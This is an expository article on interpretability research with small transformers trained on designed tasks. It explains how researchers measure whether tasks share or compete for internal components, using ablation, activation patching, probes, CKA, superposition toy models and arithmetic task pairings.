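# Small transformers trained on chosen tasks to test whether tasks share internal parts or compete for them

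## What it means for tasks to share or compete, and how it is measured

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the symbols that come next; nearly all large language models are transformers. One such model may translate, add numbers and write code, all using a single set of numerical weights. It is hard to find out how these abilities fit together in the weights of a large model, because nobody has a full list of the abilities needed to predict its training data, or of how they relate. So some researchers train small transformers from scratch, many with fewer than a million weights, on tasks they design themselves, such as adding two numbers modulo 97 (keeping only the remainder after division by 97), sorting a list, or giving the distance between two cities. A task here is a rule that determines the correct output for each input.

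The researchers know in advance what the two tasks have in common. After training, they look inside the network to see whether the tasks use the same computation, use the same parts for different purposes, or interfere with each other.

### The parts of a small transformer

The input is a sequence of tokens, which in these experiments are single numbers, operation names or characters. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, such as a list of 128 numbers, and usually adds a second vector for the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept at each position. Attention heads carry information between positions. A head computes a weight for each position (it "attends" to those with high weight) and adds a weighted mixture of the information at those positions to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position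 separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the resulting values, called neurons, through a simple nonlinear function, then multiplies them by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Finally, an output layer turns the last vector into a score, or logit, for each possible answer, and the model's answer is the one with the highest score.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel. Each head or block adds its output to the stream, so it can influence any later one. Two tasks can therefore affect each other even if they share no heads.

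A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can switch off separately, such as a head, an MLP block or a neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in its activations (the values that pass through the network on a given input). A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a task.

Joint training means training one model on several tasks at the same time. The objective, the quantity that training minimises, is then usually a sum of the prediction losses:

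L(θ) = L_A(θ) + L_B(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights. There are two common designs, and the choice matters more than it seems to. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), one transformer learns x + y, x · y and x² + y², all modulo 97. The three tasks share everything up to the last step, where each has an output layer of its own; there are 9,409 possible pairs, half of them for training, and the smallest model has 315,427 parameters (weights). The input is only the pair of numbers, so the shared part has to prepare all three answers every time. Li and McClelland (2022), in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, instead put a token in front of the input that names the task, for six ways of rearranging a sequence of coloured shapes (copying, reversing, two kinds of grouping, two kinds of sorting). With a task token the network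 can prepare one answer at a time, and a component that matters for sorting may stay idle during copying. The tasks do share one output layer, though, and so they can collide there.

### A head that two tasks depend on

If switching off one attention head lowers accuracy on two tasks, the tasks overlap, meaning that both depend on the same component. Reuse is the stronger claim that both tasks use the same computation, and the drops in accuracy alone cannot establish it.

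*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in the medium-sized version of GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. In the first task, the model reads that two people went somewhere and that one of them gave something away, and it has to name the other person. In the second, it reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one of them. The last step of both tasks depends largely on the same "mover" heads. These heads do the same job in each task, copying whatever word they attend to, which is a name in the first and a colour in the second.

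Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite case in the small version, where head 2 of layer 10 both copies digits from earlier in the text and helps complete the random-looking strings at the end of web links. Ablating this head (switching it off) did more damage on each task than ablating any other head in that layer. A component with several distinct functions is called polysemantic. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features most strongly tied to each of the model's 144 heads and found only 14 heads where all ten belonged together, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. They acknowledge that this estimate rests on inspection by eye, but they also confirmed the digit-and-link head by experiment. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a similar head in another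 language model, which both continues ordered series (first, second) and completes acronyms.

Ablation results would not distinguish the mover heads from the digit-and-link head. Researchers have not found a general solution since then. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) still lists separating distinct functions within one head as an open problem.

In less obvious cases, a component matters for both tasks because every task needs it, such as an early MLP block that recodes the tokens into a usable form. Li and Subramani object to earlier work because a component that two circuits share may reflect either a common algorithm or general processing that every task needs, and overlap alone cannot distinguish the two. The tasks may also share only how they give the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse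 between a symbolic task and a natural-language task, but acknowledges that both end in yes or no, so the comparison cannot separate shared weighing of evidence from shared handling of the answer.

Counting shared components can also understate how much two tasks share, because a model may carry out the same computation in two different places. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, Merullo and colleagues found that the ten most important heads for one task and the ten for the other did not overlap, so a count of shared components would be zero. Yet several heads on the first list also acted as movers during the second task.

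### Competition for room, for weight updates and for the output

Tasks or strategies compete when a gain for one weakens another. This can happen in three places, each with a different remedy.

Tasks compete for capacity when the network has too few dimensions, neurons or heads to hold what all of them need. The limit is soft because networks can store more features than they have dimensions (superposition), though those features then interfere with each other. Competition for capacity should ease as the model grows. Li and McClelland's 2022 results seem to show this kind of competition. A two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on just one of the sorting tasks, correctly predicted 99.6% of item features on sequences longer than those in training. When trained on all six tasks, the same layout averaged 83.4%, even though the vectors were wider. Using two heads per layer raised the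 average to 97.0%. Li and McClelland held the number of parameters roughly constant across head layouts, so the one-head layout lacked heads rather than parameters in general.

Tasks compete for weight updates during training. Each step shifts the shared weights in a direction that lowers the summed loss. If training on addition would increase a weight and training on sorting would decrease it, the two updates partly cancel, and the weight moves in the direction of the larger one. This can happen even in a network with spare capacity. It may slow training or lead to a different solution, and the finished model may contain no evidence of it.

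When tasks compete for control of the output, the trained network can compute both answers, and two sets of components push the logits towards different ones. The set with the larger effect determines the output. Merullo and colleagues found a mild form of this competition. Three heads that suppress the wrong name in their first task stay active in the colour task, where their signal is noisy. Replacing their output increased the margin of the right colour by 1 to 3%. Two strategies for the same task, such as recalling a memorised answer and applying a general rule, can also compete for the output.

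Limited capacity, conflict over the output, and conflict between weight updates can all lower accuracy on task A in the joint model, so further tests are needed to distinguish them. If the loss in accuracy disappears in a wider network with the same training, capacity is the likely cause. If ablating a component that serves task B immediately restores A's accuracy without retraining, the model had already learned a solution to A, and the conflict was over the output. Conflict between weight updates has to be detected during training.

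### Why researchers build the tasks themselves

When a model trains on ordinary data, the facts, the way text presents them and the model itself are tied together, and it is hard to vary one alone. For this reason, *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) uses a synthetic set-up in which several tasks draw on one fixed set of city coordinates, so an experimenter can swap one task for another without changing the cities.

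The correct algorithm may also be known, which makes it possible to test a method for finding circuits. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) wrote four string operations as small programs and used a compiler to turn each program into transformer weights, so they knew which neurons carried out each operation. Their search method found every one of those neurons. No such check exists for a language model trained on web text, because nobody knows its true circuit.

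Even when the experimenter knows how the tasks' rules are related, training may find an algorithm that ignores the relation. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) paired addition with a closely related task, alternating addition and subtraction. This did not reduce the model size needed, whereas pairing addition with some less similar tasks did.

### The controls

The first control is a separate model of the same design trained on each task in the mixture. Without it, a low addition score in the joint model is little evidence that the tasks compete, since addition may be hard for a model of that size even when trained alone.

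A joint model sees more varied data than a single-task model, and often more of it, whether or not the tasks are related. To control for this, researchers train the task with an unrelated partner, or keep the partner and scramble the task, so that the two have no structure left to share. If the partner still helps just as much, the benefit does not come from shared structure. In an experiment by Both and colleagues, partners that had helped a model learn ordinary addition made a scrambled addition table harder to learn.

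It is easy to give single-task and multi-task models unequal amounts of data per task. Li and McClelland trained single-task models for 32,000 updates and six-task models for 38,000, with batches of the same size. If the six tasks came up equally often, each got about 6,300 updates' worth of examples in the joint run, a fifth of what a single-task model got. Their two-headed models still learned all six tasks, so that much training can be enough, but some of the one-headed model's shortfall may come from too little training.

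Ablation needs a comparison with random components, because removing any part of a network tends to do some harm. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) reports that removing 38 heads tied to the relation between countries and capitals from GPT-2 XL cut accuracy on that relation from 88% to zero, while removing 38 random heads left it at 86%. For copying names, however, removing 133 random heads lowered accuracy from 76% to 65%. Without this control, an experimenter would have attributed a loss of that size to the chosen heads. Li and Subramani match the random set to the circuit in both size and mix of heads and MLP blocks. This control is stricter because a whole MLP block usually matters more than a single head.

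Finally, these experiments need several seeds. A seed fixes the random starting weights and often the order of the examples, and two runs that differ only in seed can end with different solutions. In Li and McClelland's one-headed six-task models, accuracy on reversing a sequence averaged 64% over four seeds with a standard deviation of 24 points, so a single run could have been very misleading.

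### The measures

**Accuracy lost under ablation.** For a task A and a set of components S,

drop(A, S) = acc(A) − acc(A with S switched off)

Switching off means setting the output of S to zero or to its average over many inputs. Averages are often the gentler choice, since a zero may be a value that the later layers never met in training. To take out the general damage, Li and Subramani compute

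necessity(A, S) = [acc(A with a random set off) − acc(A with S off)] / acc(A)

and, to see whether a circuit belongs to its own task, a specificity gap: the drop on A from ablating A's circuit, minus the average drop on A from ablating the circuits of other tasks. A gap near zero means that A's circuit is no more A's than anyone else's. Ablation reveals that a component matters and leaves open what it does. It can also miss a component that does matter, if another one takes over when the first is off.

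**Activation patching.** Here the experimenter copies an activation from one run into another. Mondorf and colleagues write the result as an indirect effect. For an input x, a component whose normal activation is z, a replacement value z′ and a score m, such as the logit of the right answer,

effect = m(x with z) − m(x with z′)

In a model that both adds and subtracts, an experimenter can run "17 + 5" and, partway through, replace one attention head's output with its output on "30 + 5". If the answer changes from 22 to 35, the head was delivering the first number. To test for reuse, the experimenter copies the head's output from "30 + 5" into a run of "17 − 5". A head that does the same job in both tasks should change the answer from 12 to 25. If the answer becomes nonsense, the head is probably doing something else in subtraction. This test gives much better evidence of reuse than two ablation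 scores. The result still depends on the replacement input, because patching can only reveal what differs between the two runs. Patching alone also cannot distinguish a shared calculation from a shared way of giving the answer.

**Linear probes.** A linear probe is a linear map that the experimenter trains to read a property from the model's activations. For an activation vector h and a property z, such as a city's longitude,

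ẑ = Wh + b

with W and b fitted on some of the inputs and tested on others. The usual score for a numerical property is R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)², where z̄ is the average of z; 1 is a perfect reading, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A good score shows that the information is present. The model may make no use of it, and a property stored in a nonlinear form may escape the probe altogether. Park points to a further gap. His models allow a decent reading of city coordinates after training on quite different tasks, yet their activations differ a great deal in the directions that the probe ignores: "linear probing only surfaces what we look for".

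**Linear CKA.** Centred kernel alignment compares two whole sets of activations without deciding beforehand what to look for. The experimenter feeds the same n inputs to two models, or to two layers, and stacks the activations as rows of matrices X and Y, with the average of each column subtracted. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) passes on a helpful way to read it: the formula compares every principal component of X (a main direction of variation) with every one of Y, and counts each pair by how much of the variance the two explain. Directions with little variance hardly register, even when the task depends on them.

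*Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that raw linear CKA can be low for two networks that compute the same function from the same essential features, because it is sensitive to duplicate features and to the scale of features. For example, if X holds two uncorrelated features of equal variance and Y holds the same two with one multiplied by 3, CKA is 10/√164, or about 0.78, although X and Y contain the same information. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the standard estimate is too high when there are few inputs; a corrected estimate exists, for which a value near zero means no more agreement than chance. Park found that CKA varies substantially between models trained on the same task with different seeds, so a figure for two different tasks should be compared with the same-task figure. CKA does not change when one set of activations is rotated, so a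 high value between two models does not mean that they use the same neurons.

**Jaccard overlap of circuits.** If A and B are the sets of components in two circuits,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

that is, the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. The two GPT-2 Medium circuits that Merullo and colleagues compared have 25 heads in common out of 32, which gives 0.78. They are frank that the number depends on where one draws the line between inside and outside a circuit; theirs kept the top 2% of heads. Chance overlap rises with circuit size. Two random circuits that each contain 10% of the components have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.05, and with 50% each it is already 0.33. A small circuit that lies wholly inside a large one scores low, which is why Mondorf and colleagues also divide the intersection by the size of the smaller circuit.

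The search method may matter more than any of this. Li and Subramani ran two fast approximations of activation patching on pretrained models. The circuits the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the circuits one method found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. It therefore seems unwise to compare Jaccard figures across papers that used different methods.

**Gradient cosine.** The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest, and training steps the opposite way. With g_A and g_B for the gradients of the two tasks on the shared weights,

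cos(g_A, g_B) = (g_A · g_B) / (|g_A| |g_B|)

A small step of size η against g_A changes B's loss by about −η(g_A · g_B), so if the cosine between the two gradients is negative, a step on A alone raises B's loss. Joint training takes both steps at once, which changes A's loss by about −η|g_A|(|g_A| + |g_B| cos). At a cosine of −0.3, this raises A's loss only if B's gradient is more than 3.3 times as long as A's. A negative cosine between gradients of similar length therefore slows progress but does not raise either task's loss, at least for small steps. The cosine is measured on one batch at one moment in training, so it does not show where training will end up. Common optimisers also rescale the gradient before using it, so the actual step can differ from the one in the formula.

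**Learning transition.** This is the smallest model size at which a task is reliably learned. Both and colleagues train models of many sizes, fit an S-shaped logistic curve to accuracy as a function of size, and take the size at which the curve reaches 80% of its final height. One way to write the curve for a model of size N is

acc(N) = a / (1 + e^(−k(N − N₀)))

where a is the final accuracy, N₀ the midpoint and k the steepness. The transition then lies at N₀ + (ln 4)/k. They chose 80% over 50% because a model at the midpoint has not yet mastered the task. Since the threshold is relative to the final height, a task that never gets beyond 60% accuracy still has a transition, at 48%, and the final accuracy has to be reported with it. The measure also says nothing about mechanism, and it depends on the amount of data and on how long training lasts.

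### An invented example

In a made-up example, tasks A and B each have a learning transition at 40,000 parameters when trained alone. An experimenter trains models of many sizes on both tasks together to find the smallest that learns both.

Suppose tasks A and B each need 40,000 parameters when trained alone. If a model trained on both also needs 40,000, B requires no additional parameters. That would suggest extensive reuse, though spare room in the single-task models could also explain it. If the joint model needs 55,000, the second task adds 15,000, and 25,000 parameters seem to serve both. Both tasks use the embeddings and the output layer in any case, so these should be subtracted before the overlap is called a shared algorithm. If they account for all 25,000, there may be no reuse in the layers between them. A joint model that needs 80,000, the same as two separate networks, suggests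 no net saving. This is compatible with two unrelated solutions, and also with some sharing whose benefit is cancelled by interference. If the joint model needs 100,000, the tasks need 20,000 more together than apart, and competition is the natural reading, but the total doesn't show whether they compete for capacity or for weight updates.

This bookkeeping assumes that the parameters needed for each task simply add up, which is only roughly right. Experimenters often change model size by changing the width of the vectors, and most of the weights sit in matrices whose size grows with the square of the width. Putting two 40,000-parameter networks side by side in one transformer, each with its own half of the residual stream, would take about 160,000 parameters, half of them zeros. Even the 100,000-parameter joint model is therefore too narrow to keep the tasks fully apart, so they must overlap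 somewhat, though they may not reuse any of the same parts.

The joint figure can also fall below 40,000. Both and colleagues found pairings in which the harder task needed 2 to 7 times fewer parameters than it did alone. A network of that smaller size can evidently hold a solution that training on the harder task alone failed to find. The learning transition therefore measures the size at which training finds a solution, which may be well above the size the task requires.

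Unequal data could produce any of the four figures with no sharing and no interference. Suppose the single-task models each saw 100,000 examples, while the joint models saw 100,000 in total, 85,000 of A and 15,000 of B. Small joint models may then fail on B for lack of examples. If larger ones manage with fewer, the joint transition rises to 80,000 or 100,000 parameters, and the experimenter mistakes a shortage of data for a conflict between tasks. If the joint models train for much longer, the experimenter can make the opposite error and mistake the effect of extra training for sharing. If each single-task model would have needed only 27,500 parameters with equally long training, the joint figure of 55,000 is exactly the sum of two separate networks. If each would have needed 20,000, the same is true of the joint figure of 40,000. The safest design has two sets of single-task models, one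 matching the joint run in examples per task and the other in total training steps.

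## Features competing for a narrow layer

When two tasks together need more features than a layer has dimensions, the network has to drop some features or fit several into the same dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a network simple enough to show when each happens. The network only has to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer, and it is not a transformer.

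### The toy model

The input x is a list of n numbers, and each number counts as one feature. In a language model a feature might be the mention of a particular person. Here it is just a number, so the experimenter knows exactly which features exist. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get a shorter list h of m numbers, then uses the same matrix, transposed, to get back to n:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

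ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone, and b is a list of trained constants, the biases. Column i of W is the direction in which the hidden layer stores feature i. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight for each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The experimenter chooses the importance Iᵢ, which represents how much worse a real model would perform if it got feature i wrong. The experimenter also chooses the sparsity S, the probability that each feature is zero. When a feature isn't zero, it takes a random value between 0 and 1. A sparse feature is therefore rarely active, just as most people's names rarely appear in ordinary text.

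Training can lead the network to treat a feature in one of three ways. It can drop the feature, so the feature's column in W shrinks to zero and its output is a constant. It can give the feature its own dimension, at right angles to the directions of all the others. Or it can store the feature in superposition, in a direction that overlaps with those of other features.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all features were always active, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the network stored more than five, at first in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions. A network without the ReLU never stored more than five, however rare the features were.

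The share of a dimension that feature i receives is

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's column and Ŵᵢ is the same column scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, one in an opposite pair has D = 1/2, and a dropped one has D = 0. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. Other features settled at fractions such as 2/3 (three features arranged as a triangle in a plane) and 2/5 (five, as a pentagon). Elhage and colleagues suspect that this tidy geometry is partly peculiar to the toy model.

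### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. Elhage and colleagues trained such networks over a range of importances and sparsities, and found that the best solution switches abruptly from one arrangement to another. The calculation below, which is not from their paper, compares two fixed settings of the weights for two equally important features. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and its value is uniform on [0,1] when active. Its mean is therefore p/2, and its mean square is p/3.

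**Keeping one feature.** With W = [1, 0], feature 1 comes back exactly. Feature 2 never reaches the hidden layer, so its output is a constant. The best constant is the mean, and the expected squared error is then the variance:

p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

**Storing both.** With W = [1, −1] and zero bias, the hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only feature 1 is active, at 0.6, the hidden value is 0.6 and the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which is correct, because the ReLU has removed the −0.6. If feature 2 is also active, at 0.4, the outputs are 0.2 and 0, and both are too low by 0.4. In general, each output falls short by the smaller of the two values. For two independent uniform numbers, the smaller one, m, has density 2(1 − m), so its mean square is

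∫₀¹ m² · 2(1 − m) dm = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

Both features are active with probability p², and both outputs are then wrong, so the expected cost is

2 · p² · 1/6 = p²/3

Storing both features and keeping only one give the same loss when p²/3 = p/3 − p²/4, which gives p = 4/7, or about 0.57. Below that, storing both gives a lower loss. At p = 0.1 the loss is 0.0033 for storing both and 0.0308 for keeping only one, and at p = 0.01 storing both gives about a hundredth of the loss. If both features are always active (p = 1), storing both gives four times the loss of keeping one (1/3 against 1/12).

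The value 4/7 holds for these fixed weights. Making both weights slightly larger in magnitude lowers the loss from storing both features and moves the crossover to about 0.58, and a small positive bias raises it a little further. Importance has a much larger effect. If feature 2 matters a tenth as much as feature 1, the crossover falls to p = 0.16, and above that, dropping feature 2 gives a lower loss. The ReLU is essential because without it, the same opposite weights would give a loss of 2p/3, which is higher than the loss from dropping a feature at every p.

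Errors arise only when both features are active, so the average error depends on how often they occur together. Two features that never occur together can share the dimension without error, while two that always occur together give an average error of p/3, which is worse than dropping one. Storing their sum instead, in the direction (1, 1)/√2, loses their difference but reduces the error to p/12. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks, where features that exclude each other tended to share dimensions and features that occur together tended to be at right angles. When there were too few dimensions for that, the network kept only the sum.

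This makes the choice between the two common designs for joint training important. With a task token, as in Li and McClelland's transformer, features of different tasks need not be active together, so they should be able to share dimensions with little interference. A transformer that has to compute x + y, x · y and x² + y² for every input can't share dimensions this way, because the features of all three tasks are active at once. Two tasks that seem to compete for capacity in that design might not compete in a network of the same width with a task token.

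### Why sharing a dimension is not reuse

In the example, positive values of the single hidden dimension h carry feature 1 and negative values carry feature 2. Ablating h destroys both features, so they overlap completely by the usual test, even though the network computes nothing that serves both.

Activation patching can distinguish two features competing for a hidden dimension from two outputs using the same quantity. Suppose only feature 1 is active in one run, at 0.8, and only feature 2 is active in another, at 0.5. Copying the hidden value of 0.8 from the first run into the second changes the outputs to 0.8 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. If both outputs used the same quantity, the output for feature 2 would have changed to 0.8. It drops to 0 because the patch overwrites feature 2 with feature 1.

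Features can share neurons in the same way. When Elhage and colleagues also put a ReLU on the hidden layer, some neurons served a single feature and others, called polysemantic neurons, served several. Both kinds sometimes appeared in one network, and the number of polysemantic neurons grew with sparsity. The team also trained a network to output the absolute value of each input, and it did this with the features in superposition. Superposition can therefore affect computation as well as storage. Researchers have since asked whether attention heads can hold whole strategies in superposition.

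Features that share a dimension can sometimes reuse the same weight. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe two features that both need to be doubled. If the network stores them in opposite directions of one dimension, a single weight of 2 doubles both. This works only because both features need the same operation, since a single weight could not double one and triple the other. Olah and colleagues add that in other arrangements the features share their weights only in part.

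### Interference weights

Superposition also creates connections that no task needs. In the two-feature example,

WᵀW = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

The two 1s connect each feature to its own output, and the two −1s connect each feature to the other's output. If both −1s were zero, the network would reproduce its input perfectly. Training cannot set them to zero without dropping a feature, because each is the product of the two numbers in W.

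Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights. Their note is informal, and they ask readers to give its claims low confidence. They trained two copies of a toy model from different seeds, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful connections were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated toy model, the useful and interfering connections overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not be enough to separate the two kinds.

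A year later, Turner, Wu and Batson found interference weights in a trained language model (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code, then replaced its MLP block with a trained substitute whose 4,096 features are easier to interpret. They multiplied out the matrices between tokens, positions, features and logits to get about 331 million "virtual weights", each the direct effect of one of these items on another. They measured two properties of a virtual weight.

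Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Turner and colleagues estimate this as

effectiveness(w) = ½ · E[Var_p(a)]

where a lists the amounts that the weight adds to each logit, p is the model's probability for each possible next token, and E is the average over the data. The variance is taken with the probabilities p. A weight that raises the logit of a token with almost no chance of coming next therefore has little effectiveness, however large it is.

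Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the experimenter ablates the weight:

helpfulness(w) = E[loss without w − loss with w]

This measure is positive for a weight that improves the predictions and negative for one that worsens them. An interference weight has almost no effect on the predictions or makes them worse.

In one example, the model has to predict the final "E" of ACETYLCHOLINE after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to the logits favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it is about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from the same token, because the rest of the network outweighs it. The direct path from the token, the attention heads and the MLP block each gave their highest score to a wrong token, but "E" had the highest total because all of them scored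 it fairly high.

Interference was common but did little damage. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss, initially 3.38 nats, by about 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total harm from harmful weights was about a thirteenth of the total benefit from helpful ones, although these totals ignore the effects of removing many weights at once. In a second sample, all of the most effective weights were helpful. However, 47.6% of the weights in the larger sample were helpful on average, so removing interference would still leave a very large number of connections to explain.

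A large weight from a feature of task A to an output of task B is weak evidence that the tasks share structure, because the weight may be a by-product of narrow layers. Removing the weight and measuring the change in B's loss is a much better test, and training a second model from a different seed is a useful check. Turner and colleagues studied ordinary next-token prediction, which is not divided into known tasks, so we cannot tell from their figures how much one task harms another.

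### An easy feature and a hard one

In the toy model, the longer a feature's column in W, the more fully the network reproduces that feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that reading other networks the same way can be badly wrong, because the task with the most variance in a layer has not necessarily won the competition for that layer.

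The simplest experiment used an MLP with four hidden layers and two outputs. Its input was a list of zeros and ones. One output had to report an "easy" feature, the value of a particular input. The other had to report a "hard" feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. This kind of task, called sparse parity, is also used in pruning experiments. The remaining inputs were noise. The network learned both outputs perfectly, including on new examples.

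Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. They calculated an R² for predicting the activations from the feature's value, the reverse of a linear probe, which predicts the feature from the activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in this kind of network the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%.

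The hard feature's small share was enough to control its output. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse every hard answer, without changing any easy ones, by pushing the activations along the hard feature's direction. They needed a smaller push than for the easy feature.

Lack of room cannot explain the gap either, because the last hidden layer had 64 units and two yes-or-no outputs need only two dimensions. The order of learning explains part of the gap. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest of the gap comes from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. For example, "exactly one of X and Y" can be computed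 as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and these leave different intermediate values in the layer. The gap closed when the network learned the hard feature first and the measurement counted every pattern of the four inputs that determine that feature.

Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, even though the network computed both perfectly. An uneven mix of tasks in the training data could therefore make a rarer task look less important inside the network than it is.

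The results for transformers were more mixed. Lampinen and colleagues trained 128 transformers to read a string of letters and then report eight features of it, from matching a single letter to the parity of four matches. Just before the output, simpler features generally explained more variance, as did features that the transformer reported earlier. But these transformers reported one feature at a time, so each feature was measured at a different position, and the features did not share a single set of activations as they did in the MLP. In the part of the transformer that reads the input, no feature explained much of the variance. In transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, the depth of nesting explained the most variance in that part, more than the simpler feature of which bracket came first. In some image networks, shape explained more variance than colour, although colour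 was easier to learn. The 50% and 5% figures therefore should not be applied to transformers, but the variance a feature explained was a poor guide to its role there too.

### What this does to PCA and CKA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most, and researchers often keep only the top two to plot them. In the MLP, the top two components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. An experimenter who saw only this plot would conclude that the network had learned one task. When Lampinen and colleagues ran the network with only its top two components, it still got the easy feature right every time, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

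Comparisons between networks have the same weakness. Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a relative of CKA that compares how far apart two networks place the same pairs of inputs. According to the 2025 follow-up, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Even networks trained on the same hard feature did not look especially similar to each other.

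A small calculation shows that the same thing can happen with linear CKA, which they did not test. Suppose a layer holds just two uncorrelated features, and the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one. The layer's CKA is 10/√101, or 0.995, with a layer that holds only the easy feature, and 1/√101, or 0.10, with a layer that holds only the hard one. If two networks share the easy feature but have unrelated hard ones, with the same ratio of variances, their CKA is 100/101, or 0.99. Real layers contain other variance, so measured values will differ, but two networks can have a CKA close to 1 when they share only their easiest feature.

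A low score can also mislead, because two networks may compute the same hard feature through different intermediate steps. This is another reason to compare the score with the one between networks trained on a single task from different seeds.

Changing the measure does not solve the problem by itself. Lampinen and colleagues got similar results when they based RSA on the angle between activations rather than the distance. Giving every direction equal weight would cause a different problem because, according to the follow-up, all but two dimensions of the MLP's last hidden layer have no effect on its behaviour. Experimenters who design the tasks have a more direct option. They know which features each task needs, so they can probe for each feature separately, however little variance it has, and then alter it to see which task's answers change.

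## Pairs of arithmetic tasks and the smallest model that learns them

In the pairings mentioned earlier, Both and colleagues found that adding a second task can lower the number of parameters a network needs. They published their first experiments in 2025 and added multiplication, more pairings and a different transformer design in a February 2026 revision.

### The expressions and the model

The tasks are operations on short lists of whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. MAX, MIN and MED return the largest number, the smallest and the median. ADD returns the sum modulo n and PROD the product modulo n, while NADD alternates between adding and subtracting. One expression can sit inside another, and the training text works from the inside out:

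add_10(1 2 add_10(3 4)) > add_10(1 2 7) > 0 = 0

The "10" is the modulus. The inner sum, 3 + 4, becomes 7, and then 1 + 2 + 7 = 10, which leaves remainder 0. Each new step follows a ">", and the number after "=" is the final answer. Each number and each operation name is a single token, so the operation name also serves as a task token. Without the intermediate steps, transformers with more than 10 million parameters failed on expressions with three levels of nesting and three numbers at each level.

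The transformer has a single layer, with one attention head and an MLP block, and applies it several times, feeding each output back in as input. Extra passes add no parameters, so the model's size depends almost entirely on its width. A layer of width d has about 12d² weights, so a model with a seventh of the parameters is about 2.6 times narrower. Both and colleagues also tried ordinary stacked layers and four heads instead of one. The sizes changed a little, but the same kinds of pairing helped.

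The test set was built around 100 triplets of numbers, such as 7, 4, 9. Every test expression contains at least one of these triplets, and no training expression does, even in an intermediate step. A model therefore can't answer by recalling triplets from training, but it could still memorise pairs, because 7 + 4 and 11 + 9 can both occur in training. At n = 26 there are only 351 unordered pairs, so high test accuracy on ADD could come from a memorised table.

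Some appendix results from the first version set the learning transition at 50% of the final accuracy instead of 80%, so their absolute model sizes are not comparable with those in the results that use 80%.

### Partners that help and partners that don't

| Tasks trained together | Effect on the size needed |
|---|---|
| ADD and PROD, n not prime | ADD needs 2.5 times fewer parameters in one setting, 3.6 ± 1.6 times fewer on average |
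| ADD and PROD, n prime | no saving |
| PROD and MAX | PROD needs fewer parameters, even when n is prime |
| ADD and NADD | no saving |
| ADD, PROD and MAX, n prime | can need more parameters than the individual tasks |

For ADD and PROD, the saving of 2.5 comes from the curves for a single modulus, apparently n = 20, which most of the main experiments use. The 3.6 is an average over all the non-prime moduli in the study. The spread around that average is 1.6, so a saving of 2.5 at one modulus is not unusual.

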